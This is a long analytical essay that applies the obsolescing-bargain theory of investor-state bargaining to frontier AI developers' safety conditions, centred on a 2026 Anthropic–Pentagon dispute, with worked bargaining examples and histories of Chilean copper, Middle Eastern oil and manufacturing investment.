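# How bargaining power shifts from AI developers to states once their systems are embedded

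## The obsolescing bargain and what it predicts for AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell those models to defence and intelligence agencies as well as to businesses and the public. Some attach safety conditions, which are limits the developer sets on the model's use or behaviour, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance or on weapons that kill without a human decision. The developer and the agency usually settle these conditions before the agency starts using the model. Do the conditions still hold once the agency relies on the model?

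A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offers a concrete example. Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) reports that the two signed a deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the contract at first bound the Pentagon to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with a model. In January 2026, about six months after signing, the Pentagon asked to drop that policy and use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons.

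Political economists have studied a similar sequence in other industries for half a century, under the name "obsolescing bargain". In such a bargain, the terms favour the investor at first, and the state reopens them once the investor cannot withdraw. The theory came from studying oil wells and copper mines in developing countries, and no published work appears to apply it by name to AI developers. Applying it to them is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely AI models resemble mines and oil wells.

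### Vernon's argument

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard University's Multinational Enterprise Project, named the theory in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). The economist Charles Kindleberger had suggested in 1969 that a host country's bargaining strength might grow with time, as Thomas and Worrall point out in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1990). In Vernon's version, the investment itself gives the state leverage, because the state can threaten it to extract concessions.

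The business scholars Eden, Lenway and Schuler restate the argument in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A state has copper in the ground but lacks the capital and skill to extract it. A multinational company has both and can choose among several countries, so the state attracts it with generous terms.

The company then spends heavily on shafts, smelters and railways, assets that Eden and colleagues describe as hostages. These are sunk costs, which the company cannot recover by leaving. Before building, it could answer a bad offer by going to another country, but doing so now would mean abandoning the mine.

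The company's bargaining position weakens over time in two further ways. First, the risk falls. When the two sides signed, nobody knew whether the ore would repay the cost of digging, so the state offered generous terms to attract an investor. Once the mine runs at a profit, those terms look excessive, especially if the profits exceed what either side expected and flow abroad to the parent company. Second, the state gains expertise. Local engineers and managers learn the trade, local firms emerge that could run the mine, and the state needs the foreign company less each year. The state then reopens the terms. Its demands can range from higher taxes to expropriation, which means taking an investor's property or control, either outright or by degrees.

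*The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries* (Woodhouse 2005) describes the same cycle in privately owned power stations. A government short of electricity offers investors a good contract. Once the station is built, the investors need 5 to 20 years to earn their full return, but the government already has the electricity it wanted. The investors' terms worsen fastest when the investment is a one-off, because a company that will build again can still withhold its next project.

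A renegotiated contract is weak evidence that a state has exploited its position unless one also knows what else changed between the signing and the demand for new terms. Woodhouse reports that the Philippine government renegotiated 29 of its 35 power contracts, yet investors continued to rate the country favourably. The government had asked for concessions at a time of extreme financial difficulty. In other countries, investors sometimes started the renegotiation themselves.

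### Hold-up and a worked example

The core of Vernon's argument is what economists call hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment that is worth less anywhere else. The gain from hold-up depends on each party's outside option, which is what that party gets if the deal breaks down. A better outside option strengthens a party's bargaining position.

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, model this formally as a bargain between a state and a multinational corporation. They assume that the two sides follow John Nash's rule and choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. Before any investment, both sides get nothing if talks break down, so two parties with identical preferences split the profit equally. After the investment, the company loses what it has built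 to the state if talks break down, so the same rule gives the company less than half, even if the price of copper and the party in power stay the same.

Their paper contains a second mechanism, which corresponds to Vernon's point about learning. The state chooses the share *P* of the resource income that the company may take. A bigger share leads the company to invest more, so total income *R* rises with *P*, though at a falling rate. *R* also rises with the country's level of development, *D*. The state's take, (1 − *P*)*R*, is largest where the rate at which *R* rises with *P* equals *R*/(1 − *P*). As the country develops, the share that maximizes the state's take falls. Any fixed share that suits the state today will therefore look too generous in ten years, and both sides can foresee this when they sign.

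With plain sums of money, Nash's rule takes a simple form. Let *V* be the total value of the deal, *s* the supplier's outside option and *g* the state's. The payment *p* that maximises (*p* − *s*)(*V* − *p* − *g*) is

*p* = *s* + (*V* − *s* − *g*) / 2.

To find the supplier's share, subtract both sides' outside options from the total value, then add half of the remainder to the supplier's own outside option. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system is worth 100 to a state and costs a supplier 40 to build.

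| Situation | Supplier's outside option | State's outside option | Payment | Supplier's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the supplier invests | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| After investing; system useless elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| After investing; system worth 30 elsewhere | 30 | 0 | 65 | 25 |
| The same, and a breakdown costs the state 20 | 30 | −20 | 75 | 35 |

Before building a system that costs 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer, the supplier can still keep its 40. Splitting the remaining 60 equally brings the payment to 70 and the supplier's net gain to 30. If the two sides bargain again after the system is built, and nobody else has a use for it, the payment drops to 50 and the net gain to 10, which is Vernon's case. If the supplier could resell the system for 30, the payment would be 65 and the net gain 25, recovering most of the loss.

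The last row shows a case that the mine example doesn't cover, in which the state has retired its old tools and retrained its staff around the new system. A breakdown would now leave the state 20 worse off than if it had never signed. That 20 is a switching cost, meaning the money, time and capability a customer loses by replacing a supplier. The supplier now nets 35, more than it could have had at the start.

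In the table, the supplier receives (100 + *r* + *b*)/2 after investing, where *r* is the system's resale value and *b* is the state's switching cost. Before investing, it would have received (100 + 40)/2. The supplier therefore gets a better deal after investing whenever *r* + *b* is more than the 40 it spent. An embedded system, one built into a customer's networks, contracts and daily work so that removing it is costly, can shift power in either direction, depending on which side is more tightly tied to the other.

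The supplier can also do much worse than in Vernon's case. If the state can seize the system and run it for a value of 40, the state's outside option rises to 40, the payment falls to 30, and the supplier receives 10 less than it spent. A larger investment has a similar effect. Had the system cost 60 to build, with no use elsewhere, the supplier would have agreed on 80 beforehand and received 50 afterwards. A supplier that foresees this does not build, and a project with a surplus of 40 goes undone. Hold-up therefore also harms the state by deterring investment it wanted.

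Both the formula and the table treat the original contract as worthless once the building is finished. This was nearly true for Vernon's companies. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal observe that a state and a foreign company may choose New York or London law for their contract, but that courts there cannot impose substantial penalties on the state. The table also leaves out future dealings between the two sides, which Thomas and Worrall model. In a single round, the state would certainly seize the output, so the company would stay away. Over many rounds, a state that wants more investment later has a reason to keep its word now. The contracts that survive in their model begin with too little investment, let it grow, and delay the state's rewards. Even so, the company's expected returns decline over time, so the prospect of future dealings slows the loss of bargaining power that Vernon described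 but does not reverse it.

### From price to conditions

A ban on domestic surveillance is harder to compromise on than a price, so the state mostly has to choose between trying to remove the ban and living with it. A rational state will reopen a developer's condition when the chance of success, multiplied by the benefit of removing the condition, exceeds the harm the state would suffer by forcing the change.

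A supplier's condition might rule out uses worth 20 to the state. An attempt to remove it has a 50% chance of success and, win or lose, brings losses of 12 from litigation, political trouble and interrupted service. The expected gain is only 10, so the state leaves the condition alone. Then a rival supplier appears with a comparable model. A quarrel with the first supplier no longer threatens much interruption, so the expected losses fall to 5 and the state reopens the condition, even though neither its wording nor the supplier's behavior has changed.

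Embedding has two opposing effects on this calculation. It raises the cost of forcing a change, because a quarrel with the supplier disrupts daily work that depends on its model. It can also raise the cost of the condition, because an agency that uses a model every day discovers more things it would like to do with it. If the cost of the condition in the example rises from 20 to 30, the expected gain becomes 15, and the state reopens the condition even at the old forcing cost of 12.

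The supplier's outside option affects the state's chance of success, because a company that can live without the contract is less likely to yield. If its readiness to walk away cuts that chance to 20%, the attempt is worth 4, and the condition holds even against a forcing cost of 5. But if the rival sells a comparable model without the condition, the state can get the forbidden uses by changing supplier, and the limit remains only in the terms of a company that no longer has the customer. A developer that cares about what the state does, and not only about its own part in it, has to count this outcome as a loss. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) opens with news of a change of supplier, with OpenAI, a competing American developer, in as a Pentagon supplier and Anthropic out.

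### Contractual, trained-in and monitored conditions

The forcing cost also depends on how the developer imposes the condition. A developer can write a limit into the contract, train the model to respect it, or watch how the customer uses the model and step in.

A contractual condition is a promise by the customer. It can be precise and draw distinctions that no software could, such as whether an operation has a lawful warrant. But the promise does not change what the model can do. If the state persuades or frightens the developer into signing a new clause, the limit can be removed immediately, without any engineering work. The developer also has to learn of a breach before it can object.

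A trained-in condition is a tendency of the model to refuse certain requests. It works even on a closed network where the developer cannot monitor use. To remove it, the state needs a differently trained model, so it has to win the developer's cooperation, obtain a court order or statute for compelled assistance (a legal order that makes a company help the state use, open or alter its own product), or get hold of the model and have its own staff retrain it. Each of these takes more than a signature. The drawback is that a model without access to the warrant may refuse lawful work or agree to unlawful work, and each mistaken refusal makes the condition more of a burden on the state.

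To monitor use, the developer, or software under its control, must see the requests and answers and be able to suspend service. The developer can then catch patterns of use that no single request would reveal. Intelligence agencies have more reason to resist monitoring than any other condition, because it shows an outsider what they are doing. If the state moves the model onto computers the developer cannot observe, monitoring ends, even if the contract and the model's training stay the same.

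The limits at issue in 2026 seem to have been mainly contractual rather than built into the model. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* reports that Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, has fewer guardrails than the ordinary versions, but that the contract still prohibited spying on Americans and building weapons that kill people without human oversight. Anthropic also publishes a "constitution" that sets out the conduct it trains Claude towards. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that this document played no role in the confrontation, because Anthropic acknowledges that it does not govern military deployments. On the reasoning above, contractual limits were the ones the state could most easily try to remove.

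### How well AI fits the theory

The parts of Vernon's story have rough counterparts in AI. The defence agency corresponds to the host state, and the developer to the mining company. Safety conditions are the terms that favour the developer, as low taxes favoured the mining company. Rival developers and the agency's own engineers correspond to the local firms that learn to run a mine.

Some writers on AI have made arguments close to the theory without naming it. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) classify dealings between states and AI companies by which side acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. They object to treating the relationship as simply a contest, since governments subsidise developers and developers equip governments. Vernon's theory adds that bargaining power shifts to the state after the company has invested. *The End of the Foundation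 Model Era* (2026) reaches a conclusion much like Vernon's, that the state will inevitably refuse to let a private usage policy override its own judgement of what is lawful. But the state could refuse on that ground whether or not the developer had invested anything. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, also expected Anthropic to give way in its forecast *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026).

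The fit between the obsolescing bargain and AI developers is doubtful in at least four places. Most obviously, Vernon's companies were foreign, while the American developers are dealing with their own government. A mining company could ask its home government to press the host. A developer in a dispute with Washington has no other government to turn to, and treaties that protect foreign investors do not protect it at home. The state also has more ways to threaten it. Singh and Reuel list antitrust cases, export controls and limits on access to chips and electricity. But a domestic company can sue in courts whose orders bind the government, and it can appeal to legislators and voters.

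Vernon came to see tension between multinationals and their home governments as well as their host governments. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, reviews his three best-known books on the subject and writes that the last one suggests rich countries' governments were asking their own multinationals what host governments had long asked: "What have you done for me lately?" A home government may also treat an AI developer as an outsider. The Pentagon threatened to name Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that excludes a supplier from certain procurements on security grounds. According to press reports cited in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the designation had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries.

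A second difficulty is that most of what a developer spends on training is not tied to one customer. A mine is in one place, but anyone who holds a model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, can copy them, so the developer can sell the same model to every other customer. In a break with the Pentagon, it would lose only the work on a special version, the security clearances, the engineering for classified networks and the expected revenue. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) counts business from federal agencies, defence contractors and classified networks among the costs of Anthropic's refusal, and leaves open whether commercial gains elsewhere will make up for it. In the terms of the worked example, *r* is high relative to the investment, so Vernon's effect should be weak. But copying helps the state if it holds the weights on its own machines and can keep running them after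 a break. Its outside option then improves, as it does for a government that can work a seized mine.

However, a copied model falls behind its successors within months, unlike a seized mine, which goes on yielding copper for decades. A state that takes today's model by force still wants next year's. Eden and colleagues make the same point about manufacturers, whose bargains need not decay if they keep bringing new technology. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms deliberately staged their investments, at some loss of efficiency, to have something new to offer when a government pressed them. AI developers get the same effect without that loss because they release new models anyway. But fast replacement also gives the state frequent chances to change the terms, because an agency that has to test and install a new model anyway gives up less by installing a competitor's.

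The last uncertainty is the customer's switching costs, which matter most for the direction of the prediction. Vernon's host state could often run the mine without its owner, so his argument is of little help in predicting what happens when a break would hurt the customer. An agency that has rebuilt its work around one model may suffer a good deal, but it is hard to judge from outside how much, because there is little public evidence on the cost of replacing a military AI system. States can also keep this cost down. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes an architecture in which models stay replaceable and the state keeps control. An agency that built its systems this way would lower *b* in the bargaining formula and the forcing cost in the rule for conditions. Embedding would then do little to protect a supplier, however widely the agency used its model.

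Together, these differences make it hard to defend a simple forecast that developers' bargaining power will decay. If developers have little sunk investment specific to the state, and the state would find it difficult to replace their systems, the bargaining formula predicts that developers gain power after deployment. When several developers offer models of similar quality, replacement becomes much easier, and the forecast moves back towards Vernon's prediction that power shifts to the state. On this reading, the number of acceptable suppliers matters more than the size of anyone's investment.

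### The political bargaining model

Eden, Lenway and Schuler developed a successor to Vernon's theory that allows for such cases. They were responding to a widespread view among business scholars that the obsolescing bargain was no longer a useful theory. Many studies had found that companies kept their power after entry, particularly in manufacturing, and few governments still bargained over entry at all. Their political bargaining model drops the assumptions that the decisive bargain happens at entry and that it must then decay. In the model, companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over policies for a whole industry, and Vernon's sequence is a rare special case.

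The parties' goals, resources and constraints determine the outcome of each round of bargaining. Their goals may conflict, merely differ, or overlap enough for both to gain. The value of a party's resources depends on how badly the other side wants them and what else that side could get. Political, economic or legal constraints can stop a party from using the power its resources would give it. These constraints include the party's own earlier contracts, which limit what it can agree to later. A developer that has given one agency broad freedom to use its systems will struggle to explain why the next agency should accept less, and a government that exempts one supplier from a rule will face complaints from the others.

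This model should include rival companies, whereas Vernon's had one company facing one state. In *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, Eden and Molot (2002) analyse what happens when a second wave of investors arrives after the first has settled in. The newcomers need their own bargains, which disturb the terms that the first companies had come to regard as theirs. Eden and Molot tested their propositions on the Canadian car industry, but the same analysis applies to a state that starts with one AI supplier and can later choose among several.

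The wider model also suggests how to distinguish hold-up from a change of policy. A state engaged in hold-up presses the supplier that has already invested, because that supplier has something to lose, whereas a change of policy applies to every supplier, including newcomers that have invested nothing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reported in April 2026 that federal procurement rules then in development would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Such a rule would bind a company from its first day as a supplier, so it looks more like bargaining over an industry than exploiting one company's sunk costs, although an earlier dispute with an embedded supplier may well prompt a government to write it.

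The two models also measure success differently. Researchers studying the obsolescing bargain often looked at the percentage of a local subsidiary that the foreign company still owned, which has no equivalent for a safety condition. Eden and colleagues ask instead which party came closer to its goals. By that measure, a developer can succeed if it loses a contract but keeps its limits, and can fail if it keeps the contract on terms it had called unacceptable. They also use a distinction between the result of one negotiation and the trend over many, which matters here because most disputes over AI are still in their first or second round.

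This flexibility lets an analyst explain nearly any outcome after the event by adjusting the goals, resources or constraints. Vernon's theory is easier to disprove. It predicts that an investor's terms get worse after it has sunk its capital, so a company that keeps its terms after that point is evidence against the theory.

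## Oil, copper and factories: how investors' terms changed

Chile's copper mines provide a long test of Vernon's prediction. Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, owned the largest mines for decades, and records of their taxes, sales and compensation run from the 1930s to the 1970s.

### The copper companies' terms in Chile

Long before Chile took over the mines, it was taking a growing share of the copper companies' pre-tax profits through taxation alone. The share rose from 16% in 1930 to 28% in 1940, 58% in 1950 and 69% in 1955, according to figures from Vernon that the political scientist Theodore Moran reproduces in *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*. The theory predicts this worsening of investors' terms.

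Chile's share then levelled off, at 65% in 1960 and 69% in 1964. The government wanted more copper, and the companies could still refuse to expand. Edwards (2025) explains in *Expropriation Without Compensation* that a 1955 law replaced a flat 65% tax on profits with a sliding rate. A company paid 75% if its output stayed below a threshold, and the rate fell in steps to 50% if output reached twice the threshold. Production at the three main mines rose steadily afterwards.

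Anaconda had told Chile that a good investment climate would bring large new investments, but Kennecott told the Chilean Congress that it planned no substantial investment even with the incentives. According to Moran's *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973), Kennecott's refusal made Chileans resent the company more and made the country more determined to take over its mine, El Teniente, once Chileans had the skills to run it.

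Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat, won Chile's presidency in 1964 on a promise to buy 51% of the large copper mines, a policy he called "Chileanization". His main opponent, the socialist Salvador Allende, wanted the state to own them outright. Kennecott quickly agreed to Frei's plan. Fleming (1973) sets out the terms in *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations*. In 1967 the state paid $80 million for 51% of Kennecott's El Teniente mine. The price was based on a valuation of $160 million, although Kennecott's books had valued the mine at about $72 million before a revaluation. Kennecott lent a sum equivalent to the state's payment to the new joint company for expansion. The Chilean government guaranteed the loan, which came to about $93 million with interest and was to be repaid over fifteen years from the end of 1971. Kennecott also continued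 to manage the mine and act as its sales agent.

Anaconda refused to sell its two big mines, Chuquicamata and El Salvador, in that first round. The price of copper in the United States then rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and Chile's left argued that full nationalization would have kept the windfall in the country. In 1969 Anaconda gave up 51% of both mines at book value, in exchange for state-guaranteed notes paying 6% interest over twelve years. The state also got an option to buy the rest from 1973. A new tax rule for all the mines gave Chile 91% of any revenue from copper prices above 60 cents.

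Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner* describes the agreements of 1967 and 1969 as giving the companies assurances on taxes in exchange for expanding the industry and arranging the finance. Both companies therefore committed to new projects in Chile relying on promises from a government whose term ended in 1970.

### The 1971 nationalization

Allende won the 1970 election with about 36% of the vote. Support for nationalizing the mines immediately was far wider, since the Christian Democratic candidate also favored it and the two men together won 65%. Moran argues in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975) that realizing its fate depends on decisions made abroad can lead a country to take control of an industry.

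Allende's lawyers chose a constitutional amendment because it would automatically annul the contracts Frei had signed. Congress debated it for seven months and approved it unanimously in July 1971. The amendment promised compensation at book value, less certain adjustments, and let the president deduct "excessive profits" earned since 1955. Allende counted annual profits above 12% of book value as excessive. Edwards reports that Allende's advisers had calculated a threshold of 10%, and that Allende hoped the higher figure would placate the companies and Washington.

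A simplified example shows how much this deduction could remove. Suppose a mine has a constant book value of 100 and earns 34.8% a year, the average that Codelco, the state copper company, calculated for Kennecott in Chile. Its profits above the 12% line are 22.8 a year, or about 365 over the sixteen years from 1955 to 1970, which is more than three times its book value. On the same assumptions, the former owner of any mine that averaged more than 18.25% would owe Chile money. Anaconda's average was also above that level, at 20.2% by Codelco's calculation.

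In October 1971 the comptroller general, Chile's chief public auditor, announced the results.

| Mine | American owner | State's stake before the amendment | Compensation due, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Teniente | Kennecott | 51% | −310.4 |
| Chuquicamata | Anaconda | 51% | −76.5 |
| El Salvador | Anaconda | 51% | −1.6 |
| Exótica | Anaconda | 25% | 10.0 |
| Andina | Cerro de Pasco | 30% | 18.3 |

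Edwards finds several faults in the calculation. Codelco took the companies' worldwide profit rates from their American accounts and their Chilean rates from local accounts and tax returns, which followed different rules. Book value also understated what the mines could earn. Using a 10% cost of capital, 2% annual growth and thirty more years of mining, Edwards values El Teniente at $665.5 million after debt, more than twice its book value before Chile subtracted an earlier revaluation. Codelco did not allow for the risk of expropriation either. An investor who thinks a state may take a mine will demand a higher return before building it, so part of the "excessive" profit may have been payment for the risk of the expropriation that happened in 1971.

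The timing fits hold-up well. A CIA memorandum judged that Chile's gains from cancelling Frei's agreements would be particularly large between 1971 and 1973, when it expected heavy payments to fall due on the expansion loans and on the purchase from Anaconda. The companies had already supplied the money and equipment. But the price of copper and Chilean politics had also changed since 1967, so the case cannot show that sunk costs alone would have produced the same result.

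### Why Kennecott lost less than Anaconda

Writers disagree about what Kennecott received. Edwards counts both Kennecott and Anaconda as expropriated without compensation. Eden and Molot, following Moran, write that Kennecott secured nearly full compensation and Anaconda none. The difference depends on whether one counts the expansion loan. By the comptroller's figures, Kennecott owed Chile $310 million for El Teniente. But Chile had also given Kennecott a guaranteed promise to repay the loan, and in February 1972 it said it would pay $84 million.

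By Moran's count, Kennecott's Chilean investment had an initial net worth of $69 million. Between 1964 and 1970 it earned the company about $115 million in profit, and Kennecott got at least $93 million more as compensation. Kennecott had turned part of its ownership, which a constitutional amendment could cancel, into a debt that others, including the American government, also had reasons to see paid. A White House memorandum that Edwards quotes warned that Chile might default on about $185 million owed for the majority stakes, and that American public insurance covered about $85 million of this for Kennecott. Eden and Molot add that Kennecott, unlike Anaconda, had built alliances inside Chile and abroad.

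Kennecott did not foresee how far Chile would go. According to Moran, many in Santiago expected the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, who might let a little international pressure influence how much the companies received. The company's preparations still protected its money, but they did not help it keep control of the mine.

The compensation changed again after the army overthrew Allende in 1973. The companies reached new settlements with the military government and stood to receive far more than in 1971, according to *Compensating the Multinationals* (1975). Time's *Nationalization* reports that Anaconda estimated its losses at $462 million and Kennecott at $365 million. The new government was willing to discuss these sums but was not considering returning the mines.

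### Saudi Arabia and Iran

Saudi Arabia acquired its oil industry with much less conflict. American oil firms owned Aramco, the company that produced the country's oil, and the state bought them out in stages. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) dates the nationalization to 1974 and full state ownership to 1980, which made Saudi Arabia the last member of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, to nationalize. Chile and Saudi Arabia both began with partial stakes and ended up owning the whole industry, but Chile's last step cancelled the agreements that had governed the earlier ones.

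Mahdavi compares Saudi Arabia with Iran, which nationalized its oil in 1951. Between 1930 and 1950, Britain consistently took the larger share of the profits from Iranian oil, while Saudi Arabia and the United States split the profits from Saudi oil almost equally. Mahdavi argues that a leader who thinks the foreign side is taking too much has a political as well as a financial reason to seize the industry, and that companies can reduce this risk by offering to renegotiate first. Iran suffered heavily for moving early, because foreign governments responded with an embargo on its oil.

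Iran and Saudi Arabia differed in much besides their profit shares, so comparing them cannot settle the point. Mahdavi's advice also has a limit, since a fairer split may have delayed the Saudi state's takeover by two decades but did not prevent it. Venezuela also raised its share of its oil companies' profits, from about half in 1950 to about two-thirds by the 1960s, and its president was talking of taking over the industry by the early 1970s. The difference between the two routes mattered a great deal to the owners, who could go on earning for years under a slow renegotiation, but they lost their original terms either way.

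### When states expropriated, and why they stopped

Expropriations became much more common at the end of the 1960s. Fleming cites a State Department count of 51 takings of American-owned businesses in non-communist countries between 1961 and 1968, or about six a year. The count for January 1969 to late 1971 is 64, or more than twenty a year.

Oil followed a similar course a little later. In a summary of their research for VoxEU, the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin count 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil prices were at historic highs. Nationalizations almost disappeared after prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned when prices were high again in the 2000s.

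Prices are one explanation for the fall, and another is that states had already taken most of what they could. Mahdavi, who counts the founding of national oil companies instead of individual seizures, finds 45 nationalizations since the 1930s. He reports that by 2012 national companies controlled between 73% and 95% of the world's reserves, depending on how shared fields are assigned. But the revival in the 2000s suggests that a shortage of targets was only part of the reason, because several governments had by then let foreign companies back in and could take from them again.

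Later, states often took control without formally seizing assets. In December 2006 Royal Dutch Shell sold a controlling stake in Sakhalin-2, a Russian oil field, to the state-controlled company Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw its licence. In 2007 ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned projects worth billions of dollars in Venezuela, while other companies stayed and gave up their controlling interests. A count of formal seizures would leave out some of these forced sales, so a low count does not by itself mean that investors kept their terms.

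*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), the published version of the economists' study, extends the sample to 2006 and tries to explain why a government would seize an industry that foreign companies run more efficiently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state receives 60% of an oil field's income under its contract. The field earns 100 this year, so seizing it would bring the state another 40 now. Seizure would also cost the state 50 in later years, through worse management and lost investment, so the state leaves the company alone. If a brief price spike then doubles this year's income while the later losses stay at 50, the immediate gain rises to 80 and seizure becomes profitable.

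In principle, a tax that rises with the price would avoid this. The state would get more money in good years, and the company would still have a reason to drill. But the government enforces its own contracts, so whether it keeps to the terms depends on how much it wants future investment and on whatever checks limit the people in office. Chile introduced a tax of this kind in 1969, for copper prices above 60 cents, and it lasted about two years.

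Guriev and colleagues tested the argument by comparing years in which a government seized an oil company with years in which it did not. Nationalization was more likely when the oil price was high relative to its long-run trend, and when a country scored low on either of two measures of its institutions, the limits on its executive and its level of democracy. The results held when they compared each country only with itself in other years, so they can't be explained by some countries always being more hostile to foreign companies than others.

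Mahdavi's data on 65 countries from 1945 to 2005 support both results. They also show that states were more likely to nationalize after others had done so, probably because each successful seizure made retaliation against the next one less likely. This matters for interpreting the 1970s, when high prices and the example of other countries both pushed governments toward nationalization.

Two of the best-known nationalizations do not fit the statistical tendency. Iran nationalized when oil prices were low and its ruler faced relatively strong constraints for a country that was not a democracy. Chile's elected congress voted unanimously to take over the copper mines, and checks on the executive protect investors only if the people who exercise them disagree with the executive.

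### Why factories were different

The management scholar Stephen Kobrin tested the theory outside mining and oil in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987). He used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries, and measured the share of each subsidiary that the parent company owned. Many governments at the time wanted foreign firms to take local partners, so a company that kept full ownership had presumably bargained well.

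Ownership is an imperfect measure of bargaining, as Kobrin acknowledged, because it leaves out what each side wanted. Donald Lecraw had proposed a correction in 1984:

success = (actual share − host's goal) / (company's goal − actual share)

If a company owns 60% where it wanted 100% and the host country wanted it to have 50%, it scores 10/40, or 0.25. If it wanted 66% and the host wanted it to have 40%, the same 60% scores 20/6, or about 3.3. Lecraw estimated each company's goal from the highest share it held in any country, and each host's goal from the lowest share any company held there. Kobrin couldn't do the same because some companies had too few subsidiaries and some countries had too few investors.

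A parent company's ownership share is also capped at 100%, so a firm with just enough bargaining power to keep full ownership looks the same in the data as one with far more. Kobrin therefore used a statistical model designed for capped data. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, but the main findings did not change when he allowed for them separately.

Kobrin found that relative bargaining power did explain the ownership of subsidiaries, as the theory says, but found no inherent decline in companies' power like that in mining and oil. Power could shift to the host country where technology was mature and the subsidiary worked largely on its own. Where technology kept changing and a factory belonged to a network of plants in several countries, the company's power declined very slowly and might even grow. A host that seized such a factory would not get the next design or the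 foreign plants that used its parts. However, the study compared subsidiaries across countries and did not follow them over time, so Kobrin inferred the speed of decline from differences between industries.

An earlier study by Nathan Fagre and Louis Wells (1982) had also used ownership, with different corrections. As Kobrin describes it, they took a company's share of a subsidiary and subtracted its average share of its European subsidiaries, where governments seldom restricted ownership. A company that owned 60% of a subsidiary in India would score −40 if it owned all of its European subsidiaries, but −10 if it averaged 70% in Europe. They also adjusted for the average American holding in each host country. Companies with advanced technology, or whose subsidiaries exported much of their output, kept larger shares. Competition from other foreign firms reduced the share a company could keep.

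Mexico's car industry contradicted Vernon's prediction most strongly. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found, in Eden and Molot's summary, that the government was strongest when the car makers wanted to enter, because it controlled access to Mexican buyers. Once the factories were running, Mexico was the more dependent side, because local suppliers and dealers relied on the companies and the country still needed their technology.

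The main evidence on the other side comes from India. In *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, Vachani (1995) tracked how much ownership foreign manufacturers kept over fifteen years after India passed restrictive legislation, and found that their bargaining position did weaken. American companies kept a smaller proportion of their original shares than British and other European ones. Vachani also measured what the government gave companies in return for selling shares, which earlier studies had left out. This matters because a company that received something valuable for its stake lost less than its ownership figures suggest.

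The Indian decline began with a law, so it may reflect a change of policy more than the gradual effect of sunk costs. Companies with more intensive technology and larger investments were better able to resist over the longer term, according to Eden and Molot's account of the study. The result for size fits Vernon's theory poorly, because a larger fixed investment should give the state more leverage over the company. But it may also mean the state has more jobs and output to lose. Some factors that helped a company obtain a large share mattered less, or worked differently, in keeping it, so a strong opening contract is a poor guide to how long its terms will last.

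These studies say more about companies than about the states they faced. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE-state bargaining*, propose that a state's goals be written as

*U* = *a* Σ*u*ᵢ + (1 − *a*) *PB*

where Σ*u*ᵢ is the welfare of all citizens added together, *PB* is the private benefit to the political elite, and *a* runs from 0 in a pure autocracy to 1 in a perfect democracy. Two states could then treat the same investor differently because they value different things. An elite that wants jobs for its supporters may seize a company even if national income falls. The state's outside option also includes domestic firms, which may be less efficient but bring political benefits that a foreign owner cannot match.

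Bhaumik and colleagues illustrate this with the car maker Daimler. In the 1980s China expected foreign investors to transfer technology, work with local partners and build up Chinese suppliers. The United States let Daimler set up a wholly owned subsidiary after fairly standard talks about jobs and subsidies. Bhaumik and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it on data. It implies that a change of government can alter the bargain even when the investment and the technology stay the same, as happened in Chile between Frei and Allende.

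### What predicted the loss of terms

Fixed assets made investors vulnerable, but less reliably than the mining cases suggest. Oil companies in Canada could not move the oil, but they could withdraw much of what the country needed to extract it. Barbara Jenkins's 1986 study of Canada's National Energy Program, which Eden and Molot also summarize, describes how they defeated the policy by moving their drilling rigs abroad, cancelling new investments and enlisting the American government.

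Mature technology seems to explain much of the gap between mines and factories. Chile could run its copper mines without the Americans. Moran reports that the mines produced about 712,000 tonnes in 1971, 13% more than in the companies' best year, although costs rose and output fell well short of the companies' expansion target. An industry can also become harder or easier for a state to take over as its technology changes. Kobrin notes that oil companies recovered some bargaining power when drilling moved into deep and difficult waters.

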